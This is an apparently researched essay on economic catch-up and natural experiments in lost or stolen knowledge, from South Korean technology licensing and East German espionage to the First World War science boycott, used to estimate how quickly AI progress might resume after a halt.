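The simple model predicts much of the slowdown after 1973. If Japan had kept closing its gap with the United States at 6.3 per cent a year, its growth would still have fallen from 8.1 per cent a year before 1973 to about 3.6 per cent afterwards, because the gap was now much smaller. The same calculation gives growth of 2.9 per cent for West Germany. The smaller gap and slower growth in the United States therefore account for most of the slowdown in Japan and about two thirds of it in West Germany.

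The narrowing gap can't explain all of the slowdown, or why it came so suddenly. Abramovitz found that the correlation between countries' initial productivity and their later growth went from −0.90 in 1960–73 to −0.13 in 1973–79. A closing gap should weaken the correlation gradually. Oil prices quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, just after the system of fixed exchange rates had broken down, and fewer workers were left on farms to move into other jobs. The economist Mancur Olson blamed interest groups, which he thought had accumulated privileges during the long peace. The end of postwar rebuilding may also have contributed. Eichengreen and Ritschl found that countries with larger wartime losses slowed more sharply after 1970, and Vonyó argues that the boom ended when reconstruction did. Growth from rebuilding and growth from copying both fade as a country nears its target, so we can't tell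 from the slowdown how much each had contributed to the boom.

Not all the followers caught up with the United States. According to Crafts (2004), in *Fifty Years of Economic Growth in Western Europe*, productivity grew faster in almost every Western European country than in the United States until 1995. Then information technology began to raise American productivity, and Europe was slower to benefit. According to Crafts (2012), the average Western European country fell further behind between the mid-1990s and the financial crisis. He suspects that Western Europe's education and strict employment protection suited the older industrial technology better than information technology.

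### The leader's own growth

The United States had most of the advantages that economists credit for the postwar boom. It had educated workers, large firms, plentiful capital and expanding trade, and its factories were undamaged by the war. Yet its income per person grew by only 2.5 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973, less than a third of Japan's rate. This was still good by American standards, since the rate between 1870 and 1913 had been 1.7 per cent.

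Britain had led the world before that, and its growth was slower still. Crafts and O'Rourke (2013), in *Twentieth Century Growth*, put its total factor productivity growth at 0.3 per cent a year in the late eighteenth century and 0.7 per cent between 1831 and 1873. Britain could import few useful methods from other countries, so its engineers had to work out most improvements themselves. Steam power's contribution to British productivity growth peaked nearly a century after James Watt's patent, at only about 0.4 percentage points a year.

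The United States, the technology leader, also had one period of rapid growth. Its output grew by more than 8 per cent a year between 1933 and 1937, as it recovered from the Depression. Most of this growth came from idle workers and factories returning to use. But American laboratories had continued their research through the slump, so firms also had better methods to adopt when customers returned, which made the recovery faster. In the simple model, T had kept rising while the economy's use of technology faltered.

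Fast growth in these cases came from using methods that already existed, which a country had either lost the use of or not yet adopted. None of the cases includes a leader that stopped inventing and then started again, so they can't show directly how fast such a leader would grow afterwards. Abramovitz's example of machine replacement shows why relying on existing methods would limit it. When the leader replaces a twenty-year-old machine, it gains whatever people have discovered since it bought the old one. If everyone stopped inventing for ten of those years, it gains only ten years of progress, and no better machine exists abroad to make up the other ten.

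## South Korea and the countries that did not catch up

Rebuilding explains much less of South Korea's growth than of West Germany's, because South Korea had little modern industry before its war of 1950–53. Yet its income per person grew by nearly 7 per cent a year between 1966 and 1990. Most poor countries grew much more slowly, although many of those that fell behind had as much existing technology to copy as South Korea did. Collins and Bosworth (1997), in *Economic Growth in East Asia*, put average growth between 1960 and 1994 at more than 4 per cent a year in China and seven other East Asian economies, 2.6 per cent in the industrial countries, and less than 2 per cent in the rest of the developing world.

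### How South Korean firms copied

Between 1973 and 1979 President Park Chung-hee's government pushed South Korea into steel, chemicals, machinery, electronics and transport equipment. It judged that buying foreign technology would work better than developing its own, and the country spent only about 0.46 per cent of its GDP on research and development then. Firms that bought technology abroad had to file the contract with the government. Choi and Shim (2026), in *Industrialization and the Big Push*, digitised these files, which record 1,634 contracts between 1970 and 1982. The seller was Japanese in 57 per cent of the contracts and American in 21 per cent.

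Nearly all the contracts were for blueprints or training. The seller had to make sure that the Korean factory could make a particular product to an agreed quality by an agreed date. Its engineers trained Korean workers to design the process, build the production line and run the machines, which the buyer ordered separately. *From Adoption to Innovation* (Choi and Shim, 2024) gives examples. In February 1978 Samsung agreed to pay a Japanese company $800,000 for know-how in making colour televisions, and five weeks later LG bought similar help from Hitachi for $100,000 plus 3 per cent of sales. Firms also learned by taking products apart to work out how to make them (reverse engineering), but no contracts were filed for this.

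The state made the purchases cheaper by guaranteeing foreign loans, which let chosen firms borrow at low interest. Firms with such loans signed about half of the contracts made during the push. *Engineering Economy* (2026) reports that the tariffs accompanying this support were very high on consumer goods, so that firms earned good profits at home, and very low on the machines they needed to import. A firm that missed its export targets lost its protection. This condition probably mattered a great deal, because foreign customers can refuse a poor copy that a firm could still sell to captive customers at home.

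Firms that buy foreign technology may be better run to begin with, so Choi and Shim looked for contracts that had failed for reasons outside the Korean firm's control, such as the foreign seller going bankrupt, changing its managers or suddenly demanding new terms. They matched each firm that lost its contract with up to three similar firms in the same region and industry that had signed in the same year and received their technology. Seven years later, the firms with the technology had gained 61 per cent in sales and 101 per cent in revenue productivity (revenue for a given amount of labour and capital) relative to the firms without it. The gains built up over four years and then levelled off, much as the gains from American machines did in Italy. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, because there were only 38 matches and the productivity measure also rises when a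 firm charges more.

Neighbouring firms gained as well, so a country's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of what each firm can do alone. When the share of local firms with foreign technology rose by one percentage point, sales at firms in the same industry that never bought any rose by 2.7 per cent. Case studies suggest that workers took what they knew to new jobs. Firms were also more likely to buy technology if others nearby already had. In Choi and Shim's model, South Korea without the subsidies would have settled into a less industrial economy, with heavy manufacturing's share of GDP 27 per cent lower.

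### Samsung and memory chips

In memory chips, South Korea caught up with leaders who were also advancing quickly. Samsung licensed basic process technology from the American company Micron in the 1980s and overtook it within two decades, according to *Engineering Economy*. Samsung made its first 64-kilobit chip in 1983, about four years after the leaders. In 1992 it became the first to develop a 64-megabit chip, which had a thousand times the capacity.

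Samsung covered about thirteen years of the leaders' progress in nine years. Only four years of that progress was available to copy when it started. Its rivals worked out much of the rest while Samsung was catching up, and Samsung increasingly made its own discoveries.

Chinese firms are now closing in on South Korea in the same way. ITIF, an American technology think tank, wrote in July 2026 that South Korea still led in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used alongside AI processors, but that China's CXMT was advancing faster than many people in Seoul had expected.

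### Young's productivity figures

South Korea's overall growth rate is a poor measure of how fast it took up foreign technology. In *The Tyranny of Numbers*, Young (1995) argued that most East Asian growth came from adding workers, schooling and capital. According to the working paper behind the article (Young 1994), South Korean investment rose from about 5 per cent of GDP in the early 1950s to nearly 40 per cent in 1991, and the share of workers with at least some secondary schooling rose from 27 per cent in 1966 to 75 per cent in 1990.

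The table shows Young's published estimates of how many percentage points a year capital, labour and total factor productivity each added to growth from roughly 1966 to 1990. Felipe and McCombie (2023) collect these estimates in *Is Anything Left of the Debate about the Sources of Growth*. The South Korean and Taiwanese figures exclude farming.

| Economy | Output growth | From capital | From labour | From productivity |
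|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 10.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Taiwan | 9.4 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Singapore | 8.7 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Hong Kong | 7.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Young thought these productivity figures respectable but unremarkable, since several rich and Latin American economies had done as well over equally long periods. The economist Paul Krugman made the argument famous in 1994. He compared East Asia with the Soviet Union, which had also grown fast by accumulating capital before it stagnated.

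By Young's figures, more than 80 per cent of South Korea's growth came from sources that do not depend on an advancing frontier. An AI company could likewise increase its revenue during a halt by running its existing models on more chips to serve more customers, but this would not recover any of the lost progress.

Hsieh (2002) made the main statistical reply in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, which measured productivity from wages and returns on capital instead of from quantities. If Singapore had added capital without improving its technology, each addition should have earned less than the last, but the return on capital stayed constant. Hsieh concluded that productivity had grown faster than in estimates like Young's, by more than 2 percentage points a year in Singapore and 1 in Taiwan. The two methods gave similar results for South Korea and Hong Kong. Fernald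 and Neiman (2010), in *Growth Accounting with Misallocation*, later traced the discrepancy in Singapore to subsidies, taxes and monopoly profits, and arrived at an estimate close to Young's. Young's low figure for South Korea has therefore held up well as a measurement.

Nelson and Pack (1999), in *The Asian Miracle and Modern Growth Theory*, agreed that capital was important but argued that the critical step was learning to use it productively. A firm needs some idea of how to build ships before it orders cranes for a shipyard. The government's cheap loans paid for both foreign know-how and the machines that went with it, but Young's method counts the machines as capital.

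Felipe and McCombie add that even if capital and labour account for three quarters of growth, growth would not necessarily have been three quarters as fast without new technology, because investment would have been less worthwhile and there would have been less of it. South Korean output per unit of capital fell by 3.3 per cent a year between 1966 and 1990 even though firms could keep buying better machines, and it would presumably have fallen faster without them. Young's 1.7 points therefore probably understate South Korea's gain from foreign technology, but the country's growth of 10 per cent a year greatly overstates it.

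### Decades without convergence

Other countries had access to much the same foreign technology but fell further behind. Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes calculate from Maddison's tables that income per person in the richest group of countries was 3 times that in the poorest group in 1820 and 19 times in 1998. The ratio rose by three quarters between 1950 and 1998, while Japan and Western Europe were catching up.

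They attribute the divergence to the rise of modern research and development in the nineteenth century, which sorted countries into three "convergence clubs". Countries with enough skilled people took up research and grew faster. A middle group could only adapt what others had invented, and in the long run it grows as fast as the leaders but remains further behind them than before. The poorest group grows more slowly than the rest indefinitely. The top club was very small, and in 1996 eleven countries carried out more than 95 per cent of the world's formal research and development.

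In this model, the poorest countries do not catch up by copying because they gradually lose the ability to copy. An hour of schooling produces fewer useful skills where the teachers, classrooms and laboratories are out of date, while frontier technology becomes more complex and takes more skill to copy. A country may have only a limited time to join the top group. After that, it can still fail to catch up even if it adopts the leaders' policies and institutions.

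In this model, a halt by every country would stop the rise in the skills needed to reach the frontier and give the countries furthest behind more time to acquire them. If one country stopped while the others went on, its skills would go out of date.

The evidence changed around the time Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes wrote. Without adjusting for differences in schooling or government, Kremer, Willis and You found in *Converging to Convergence* that there had been a trend since 1990 towards poor countries growing faster than rich ones, and that they had actually done so since 2000. Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, writing for the Center for Global Development, found the same pattern in three datasets, with weak convergence from about 1990 and strong convergence over the following decades.

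Mendez (2026), a reproduction under the same title as Kremer and colleagues' paper, measures the change by the slope of a line relating growth to the log of income. The slope was positive in the 1960s, when richer countries grew faster, and negative by about 2000. It fell by 0.025 a year between 1960 and 2007. Over the whole period, this decline raised the growth of a country with a little over a third of another's income by about 1.2 percentage points a year relative to the richer country. Convergence was still slow. At 0.8 per cent a year, roughly the pace since 2000, closing half of an income gap takes nearly ninety years.

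Kremer and colleagues attribute the change partly to faster growth in poor countries and partly to slower growth at the frontier. When the frontier slows, the gap narrows even if no follower grows faster than before. If the frontier stopped, every country still growing would be converging on it. A narrowing gap therefore does not by itself show that the world is making up for lost progress.

Acemoglu and Molina, in *Converging to Converge?*, doubt the finding and say it results from leaving out country fixed effects, which allow for lasting differences between countries. Pande and Enevoldsen, in *Growing Pains?*, accept it but think it is less good for poor people than it seems. Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan call catch-up a myth. According to AlphaGalileo's *Global North-South income gap has widened dramatically*, they found that the gap between rich and poor regions had grown by 170 to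 270 per cent since 1960. But a gap measured in money can widen even when poor countries grow faster. A country with $2,000 per person that grows by 5 per cent adds $100 per person, while one with $50,000 that grows by 2 per cent adds $1,000.

The years since 2015 have been worse for convergence. The Global Development Institute at the University of Manchester finds, in data up to 2024, that developing countries have stopped converging with one another and that the favourable worldwide trend depends on China and India. Almost half of developing economies have not narrowed their gap with the rich ones since 2019, according to *World Bank Warns Nearly Half of Developing Economies Are Falling Behind*, a BusinessTimes Ug article on the World Bank's June 2026 forecast.

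In *Growth, Interrupted*, Imam and Temple (2025) plausibly argue that the usual tendency to converge is unlikely to operate during a major crisis, such as a war or a debt default. Convergence in the early 2000s was fast partly because crises were fewer and shorter, and the shocks after 2020 have probably slowed it. Convergence could slow in this way even if the frontier had not become harder to copy.

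### From copying to inventing

Countries that catch up eventually run short of things to copy. Choi and Shim extended their data to 8,346 contracts, signed between 1970 and 1993, in which South Korean firms bought technology. They found that firms closer to the seller's productivity gained less from a purchase. These firms also paid more, probably because the seller was training a serious competitor. In Choi and Shim's model, buying technology can never take a firm beyond the seller's level, so it has to invent to get ahead.

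*From Adoption to Innovation* (Choi and Shim, 2026) estimates that foreign technology contracts supplied 31 per cent of South Korea's productivity growth in 1973 and 5 per cent in 2023, while the share from the country's own innovation rose from 2 to 24 per cent. Most of the growth in both years came from neither source, and much of that growth probably came from informal copying. These shares depend heavily on modelling choices, because an earlier version of the model, from 2024, put innovation's share in 2023 at 74 per cent.

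The patent record shows the same change. *From catch-up to frontier* (2024) places the start of catch-up between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, when South Korean firms mainly imported and imitated foreign technology. It describes the decade after the mid-1990s as a more mature stage, in which these firms started taking out American patents. South Korea's share of patents at the US Patent Office rose from below 0.01 per cent in the 1970s to 7 per cent by the 2010s, behind only the United States and Japan.

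Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti explain in *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth* (2006) why a country should change its policies as it approaches the frontier. In their model, a manager's talent matters more for inventing than for copying. Far from the frontier, a country can do well by keeping experienced managers and established firms in place and helping them invest heavily, even if this shields them from competition. Near the frontier, it needs to find people who can invent, so it should let weak firms fail and newcomers replace them. A country that keeps the old policies for too long may stop catching up, and the protected firms will have the money and the motive to lobby against changing those policies.

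South Korea subsidised purchases of foreign technology in the 1970s, introduced subsidies for domestic research in 1982, and gradually shifted support from the first to the second. Choi and Shim estimate that this shift raised welfare by 6.2 per cent. In the 2024 version of their paper, the estimated gain was 4.3 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent if the government had spent the whole budget on foreign technology and 3.5 per cent if it had spent it all on research. The best policy in that version would have moved towards research in 2003, later than South Korea did.

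Catching up overlaps with work at the frontier, because a follower often has to invent something to make a copied technology work at home. Fagerberg and Godinho (2003), in *Innovation and catching-up*, give the example of Japanese carmakers, whose market after 1945 was too small for long runs of identical cars. They changed the American system so that one factory could switch between models, with parts arriving only when workers needed them. In 1989, making a car took 16.8 hours in Japan, 25.1 in the United States and 36.2 in Europe, and American firms were learning from Japanese ones.

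After a halt in AI development, copying and inventing would again require different strengths. If a foreign or secret project had continued, the developers who had stopped would need people who could understand its methods and enough chips to use them. Engineers who had spent the halt running and improving existing products might be quite good at this. If nobody had continued, the developers would need researchers who could find something new, and those are the people most likely to have left or lost practice while research was forbidden. In the simple model, a halt could lower h, the rate of invention, while leaving φ, the speed of copying, almost intact.

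A halt could slow even the copying of known technology. South Korean firms took about four years to get the full benefit of a purchase, even with foreign engineers on site, cheap loans for machines and neighbours to learn from. AI developers would probably be faster, but a halt that broke up their teams or stopped them buying chips would take away some of the same advantages.

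## Foreign knowledge lost, stolen and restricted: three natural experiments

Some South Korean firms lost a foreign technology contract through bad luck, which let Choi and Shim measure what the contract would have been worth. Economists have studied similar events on a larger scale. The First World War cut scientists off from research in enemy countries. East German spies supplied some industries with far more Western technology than others. In 2001 the US government limited its funding of stem-cell research while other countries carried on. Economists call such events *natural experiments* because they change one thing for some people and not for others, for reasons mostly outside those people's control, so the second group shows roughly what would have happened to the first without the change.

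These cases show how much researchers lose when they cannot use other people's latest work, and how much they recover once they can use it again. None of them was a worldwide halt, because somebody kept advancing in each case.

### Scientists cut off by the First World War

Before 1914, German scientists had won more than 40 per cent of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, British scientists 20 per cent and French scientists 15 per cent. The First World War then divided Germany and the other Central Powers from the Allies, who included Britain and France. A leading German chemistry journal used to reach the Harvard library in about 26 days, but in 1917 it took about 500. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott that kept Germans and their former allies out of international associations and many conferences until 1926. Germany sent 70 delegates to the International Congress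 of Mathematicians in 1912, none in 1920 or 1924, and 106 in 1928.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used this split to measure how much scientists depend on discoveries made elsewhere. They followed 8,734 scientists who had university posts by 1914 and counted their papers in 160 leading journals each year from 1905 to 1930. Because the war disrupted almost everyone's work, a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading, so they sorted scientists by how often their field, in their country, had cited the enemy camp's best papers before the war. In the main analysis, the best papers were the 1 per cent that other scientists have cited most. American biochemists had relied heavily on Germany, and 32 per cent of their references to frontier research were to work from enemy countries, compared with 6 per cent for American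 biologists. If access to German research mattered, the biochemists' output should have fallen further than the biologists'.

Scientists lost touch with research on the other side. Among references to work from the previous five years, the enemy camp's share fell by about 85 per cent relative to the share of research from home. Scientists went on citing the enemy's pre-war papers, so most of them probably left out the newer ones because they had not seen them, not out of spite. Scientists in neutral countries cited foreign research as much as before.

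After 1914, American biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had changed in line with the biologists'. Italian physicists, who had relied on enemy research more than almost anyone, published 55 per cent fewer relative to a field that drew only on frontier research from home.

The most important work declined the most. Iaria and colleagues identified the papers that led to Nobel Prize nominations. Before the war, a scientist in a field that relied on foreign research had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of publishing such a paper in a given year. In a field like American biochemistry, the estimated fall was about as large, so the chance almost disappeared. These scientists also introduced fewer new terms (the period's new words included "isotope" and "magnetron"), and fewer of their terms appeared in later American patents.

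The loss was about twice as large for scientists who had relied on the enemy's top 1 per cent of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3 or 5 per cent, so a few papers seem to have mattered far more than the rest. Scientists with above-median productivity lost 5 to 15 times as much output as less productive scientists, who nevertheless lost a larger share of their output.

Contact resumed gradually. By 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as fast as before the war, and after 1926 few conferences excluded Germans. Citations between the two sides began to recover after 1919 but remained below their pre-war level. By 1930 the output of scientists who had relied on enemy research had still not recovered relative to that of their colleagues. Under the simple model, these scientists should have advanced unusually fast once they could read the discoveries that had piled up on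 the other side.

The choice of scientists may explain part of this. Everyone in the comparison already had a university post in 1914, and a biochemist who was 40 then was 56 in 1930. Iaria and colleagues adjusted for career stage but did not follow younger scientists. Those scientists may have found it easier to learn what the Germans had been doing, so whole fields could have recovered even if their older members did not.

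The loss of foreign knowledge is also hard to separate from the war's other effects. The results hold up when Iaria and colleagues leave out chemists, many of whom were working on poison gas, and when they allow for each country's war deaths. They also found a sharp decline when they compared only fields within the United States, where there was no fighting. However, scientists who had relied on research from friendly foreign countries may have lost output too, about half as much as those who had relied on enemy research. That estimate is imprecise, and in the main analysis the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Some of the loss may therefore reflect the general difficulty of working with foreigners in wartime. The Nobel result is based on only 234 nominees.

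Even so, the size of the losses suggests that a follower's own rate of invention depends on what the leader discovers, which the simple model ignores. In that model, a follower that is four months behind a halted leader and has been inventing at half the leader's pace draws level after 5.5 months. If losing the leader's new findings cut the follower's own invention by a third, roughly the loss among American biochemists, it would need 7.3 months. A twelve-month halt would then delay the frontier by 10.4 months instead of 8.8. The effect of so short a halt would probably be smaller, because the follower's researchers would still be working through findings made before the halt.

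### East German industrial espionage

During the Cold War, Western governments restricted exports of advanced technology to communist countries, and East Germany stole much of what it couldn't buy. The Stasi, its Ministry for State Security, recruited engineers and other employees of Western firms and took requests from East German firms. In November 1986, for example, the optics and electronics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked for documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip. A source codenamed "Joker" supplied the technology in September 1988. By then, leading chip makers were already working on 4-megabit chips.

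Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, estimated what East Germany gained from industrial espionage. Their main source was the Stasi's database, which survived the end of the regime by luck. It records 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that informants sent between 1968 and 1989. Stasi staff tagged each item with keywords, such as "metallurgy", "optics" or "IBM".

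The 2017 version of the paper explains how Glitz and Meyersson matched these items to industries. They assigned as many of the 2,000 most common keywords as they could to 16 industries. An item counted towards an industry if at least one of its keywords belonged there. This placed about 152,000 items, two thirds of which concerned computers, electronics and office equipment. They divided the number of items each industry received over three years by its output. They then tested whether industries that received more items relative to output gained more on their West German counterparts in total factor productivity over the next three years.

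In the 2017 version of Glitz and Meyersson's paper, when an industry's inflow was higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how much inflows typically varied), its productivity gap between East and West Germany shrank by 6.9 percentage points more. The figure is 7.3 points in ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022). Glitz and Meyersson allowed for each country's own research, using patents as a rough measure of it.

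This is a less natural experiment than the war, because the Stasi chose its targets and might have concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore made separate estimates using only informants who were already in place in 1970, before the Stasi's later priorities could affect their placement. They also used the loss of productive informants, who probably stopped reporting because they had retired, changed jobs or feared arrest. Both methods gave larger effects than the main one. Glitz and Meyersson also checked 18 other developed countries, which did not receive the stolen documents, and found that the inflows of stolen information to East Germany did not predict which of those countries' industries would gain on West Germany.

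#### The gap that remained

Glitz and Meyersson conclude that without espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. Because the ratio was already low, the difference is only about five percentage points. By the 2017 figures, West German industry was 2.9 times as productive as East German industry in 1989, so East Germany was at about 35 per cent of the West German level and would have been at about 30 per cent without espionage. The estimate depends on modelling choices, since the 2017 version implied a ratio only about 6 per cent lower.

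Ignorance of Western methods can't have been the main reason for a gap this large. West German productivity was rising by less than 1 per cent a year, so a nearly threefold gap would equal more than a century of progress at that rate. East German engineers were nowhere near a century behind. Much of the gap must have come from central planning and its shortages, which stolen blueprints could not fix. Differences in prices and accounting also make productivity hard to compare between a planned economy and a market one.

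In computers and electronics, the productivity gap between West and East Germany grew despite espionage. West German productivity was 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. Without espionage, the ratio would have reached 6.6, according to the 2017 estimates.

Most of what the Stasi collected seems to have been of little use. Its staff gave their top grade to only 2.8 per cent of the items they assessed, and those items had by far the largest effect on productivity. Items they graded as average or valuable had no clear effect, but items with low grades seem to have helped as well, so the grades were an imperfect guide to usefulness.

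Industries close to the West German level gained the most. Each item had about three times the effect in the quarter of industries with the smallest gaps as in the next quarter, and no clear effect in the quarter with the largest gaps. The simple model uses the same copying speed φ at every distance from the frontier, but here the speed seems to have been higher for industries close to it, presumably because they had enough absorptive capacity to use what the spies sent.

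#### Theft and the country's own research

Espionage seems to have displaced some of East Germany's own research, since managers who could order Western designs from the Stasi had less reason to pay for laboratories. In the 2017 estimates, an inflow one standard deviation higher led to 0.16 fewer patent applications per million euros of output over the next three years, about half the East German average. Research may have fallen less than patenting did, because a company that has copied a stolen design has nothing new to patent.

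Theft was nevertheless worth more to East Germany than the research it displaced, at least for those twenty years. Glitz and Meyersson simulated what would have happened if the country had stopped spying and done more research of its own, and found that the extra research would have replaced only about a quarter of the lost productivity. The simulation does not capture how losing the habit of inventing might have affected the country later.

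Meyersson told a reporter that espionage is "a way to keep up" and "not a strategy to become a world leader", in remarks that OODA Loop reproduced. The historian Kristie Macrakis is more critical in the same article. East Germany copied polyurethane and the IBM 360, the leading mainframe computer of the 1960s, but she thinks espionage reached its limits in the late 1970s and 1980s, when the country tried to make advanced memory chips. Zatlin, in *Out of Sight*, uses the career of one capable spy, Gerhardt Ronneberger, to argue that the Stasi was much better at observing than at understanding what it observed. One spy's career is not enough to overturn an average across 16 industries, but it fits the finding that most items made little difference.

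East Germany could keep stealing technology for twenty years only because Western companies kept improving it. In 1970 the best memory chips on sale held one kilobit, about a thousandth of the capacity of the chip that Carl Zeiss Jena asked for. If Western companies had stopped developing chips that year, "Joker" would have had only one-kilobit chips to offer in 1988. By then East Germany could have copied them fully, and would have had to make the next advance with a research system weakened by years of copying. AI developers that have relied on copying a leader could face the same problem if the leader stopped.

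### American limits on stem-cell funding

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could spend federal money only on cell lines (populations of cells that laboratories keep growing) that already existed. They could still use newer lines if someone else paid, and scientists in Britain and several other countries did not face this limit. The policy restricted only one source of money in one country, so it was much milder than a halt.

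The limits were still a considerable nuisance. Scientists who wanted to work outside them had to raise private money and set up a separate laboratory with its own staff, equipment and supplies, according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego, who was studying how these cells become brain cells, told the magazine he was limiting his effort in the field.

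Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used publication and citation records to measure the damage. They used a method called difference-in-differences, taking the change in American stem-cell research after 2001 and subtracting the change they would have expected without the policy, judging by research the policy did not affect. This comparison matters because the field was new and growing quickly, so American output could have risen every year and still fallen far short of what it would otherwise have been.

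They found that American output was 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level. ITIF's *Federal Funding for R&D* (2012) cites this figure as evidence that private money does not simply replace public money. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and American research then began to recover.

The recovery was uneven, and Furman and colleagues attribute it to researchers at elite American institutions and to Americans who worked with foreign partners. A rich university could presumably find donors to pay for a second laboratory, but a less well-known one could not. A partner abroad could provide newer cell lines, experience of growing them, and money without American conditions attached. Americans with such partners were helping to make foreign discoveries as well as reading about them.

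Furman and colleagues note in an earlier draft that the particular form of the policy came as a surprise. Laboratories had little chance to prepare for it, which makes the comparison more convincing. But the policy also allowed the first federal funding for the field. The shortfall is therefore relative to what the United States might have done in a promising new area, and it doesn't show what happens when a government withdraws money that scientists already had.

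The recovery may also look more complete than it was. A paper with American and foreign authors adds to American output even if the foreign laboratory did most of the experiments. Some of the later growth may have come from new domestic funding, since California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004. And a return to the expected yearly output doesn't replace the papers missing from earlier years. If American output was 37.5 per cent below the expected level for two years before recovering, the country lost nine months' worth of research.

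The loss to the world was smaller because other countries carried on. If the United States would have done a third of the world's stem-cell research, and everyone else continued at their usual pace, world output would have been 12.5 per cent lower than otherwise for two years. If progress is proportional to output, the formula for a partial halt gives a permanent delay of three months. Foreign scientists could have shortened this delay by taking up projects that Americans had dropped. If every country had stopped, the delay would have been the full two years, and American scientists would have had no active partners abroad to help them recover.

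### How people got hold of the knowledge

The table compares what people copied in each case, how easily they could see it, and whether its source kept advancing.

| Case | What people copied | How visible it was | Did the source keep advancing? | What happened to the follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War and boycott, 1914–26 | Published science | Public, but late or missing in enemy countries | Yes, though the war slowed it | Output had not recovered by 1930 |
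| East German espionage, 1968–89 | Companies' documents and samples | Secret, except for what informants could reach | Yes | The gap narrowed a little but remained very large |
| American stem-cell limits from 2001 | Papers, cell lines and laboratory skills | Public, and partners could see the work in progress | Yes | Output began to recover after 2003 |

American stem-cell scientists recovered much faster than the scientists whom the war had cut off. One explanation is that they could still follow frontier research, by reading foreign journals and by visiting or working with the people who wrote for them. Iaria and colleagues suspect that such contact matters a great deal, because recognising the few important papers takes skill, and young scientists learn that skill mostly from leading ones. Italian managers who visited American factories, and South Korean firms that had foreign engineers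 on site, seem to have benefited in a similar way. The other explanation is that the stem-cell scientists were disrupted for less time. The worst of their shortfall lasted about two years, while the war and the boycott lasted twelve, long enough for many careers to change direction. Two cases are too few to show which explanation matters more.

The East German results suggest that if work continued in secret during an AI halt, the developers who had stopped could make use of any leaks. They would be only slightly behind the secret work and would have skilled engineers and suitable equipment, much like the East German industries that gained the most from stolen information. They would probably get more out of each leak than East Germany did on average. But they would still depend on somebody leaking the few important results, and most of what the Stasi's informants sent was not important.

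## Technologies whose progress stopped everywhere

In all three natural experiments, somebody kept advancing the technology. Technologies that stopped advancing everywhere and later started again are much harder to find. In such a case there would be no leader to copy, so a fast recovery would have to come from an overhang, meaning inputs that improved during the stop, such as chips for AI. Some people who worry about AI's dangers see the overhang as an argument against a pause, because a sudden jump afterwards would leave researchers less time to study each new generation of models.

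An overhang makes fast progress possible, but developers may not be able to use all of it. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman describes two extremes for progress after a halt. Developers could soon return to the path they would have followed without the halt, or they could resume at their old rate, so that a two-year halt makes everything two years late. He thinks the outcome would fall somewhere between these extremes but doesn't know where.

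He suggests imagining that someone in 2018 had enough chips to train a model as large as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and asking how much worse than GPT-4 that model would have been. If it would have been nearly as good, better chips can make up for most of the research that a halt prevents. If it would have been much worse, developers would still have to discover the missing methods after the halt.

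### The AI Impacts survey

Stein-Perlman doubted that history offered a good parallel. Jeffrey Heninger, also writing for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, searched for one and published the results in December 2023. His *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* has a one-word summary, "No".

Heninger examined several hundred graphs from two sources. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which track a technology's cost and output over time. The other source was 21 case studies that AI Impacts had made for an earlier project on sudden jumps in technology. He looked for a steady trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. When he found a similar pattern, he checked whether the pause had an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and whether better inputs explained the growth that followed. He also considered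 technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

The land speed record was the only case he found in which progress sped up after a pause with an outside cause, and it did not return to its old trend.

### Land speed records

In August 1939 the British driver John Cobb set a land speed record of 368 miles per hour (mph) on the Bonneville Salt Flats in Utah. War broke out nine days later, and industry turned to military work. Cobb added 26 mph to his record in 1947, and nobody beat that for 16 years. In August 1963 the American Craig Breedlove reached 407 mph in a car with a jet engine. His rivals Walt and Art Arfons soon had jet cars too, as Michigan Public (2024) recounts, and drivers broke the record five times in October 1964. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*, the record rose by 1.8 mph a year before the second jet car and by 164 mph a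 year from then until the end of 1965.

The table compares the record with a straight line through its 1922 and 1939 values, which rises by about 13.6 mph a year. The last column shows how much earlier the record would have reached each speed if it had stayed on that line.

| Date | Record (mph) | Speed on the old line (mph) | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1939 | 368 | 368 | 0 |
| September 1947 | 394 | 477 | 6 |
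| August 1963 | 407 | 693 | 21 |
| October 1964 | 537 | 709 | 13 |
| November 1965 | 601 | 724 | 9 |
| October 1970 | 622 | 791 | 12 |
| October 1997 | 763 | 1,156 | 29 |

By this measure, drivers recovered 12 of the 21 lost years in just over two years, then fell behind again. The line is only a rough guide, because air resistance makes each extra mile per hour harder to gain, and cars might have dropped below it even without a war. After an earlier pause, from about 1909 to 1922, the record rose about as fast as it had before, with no rebound.

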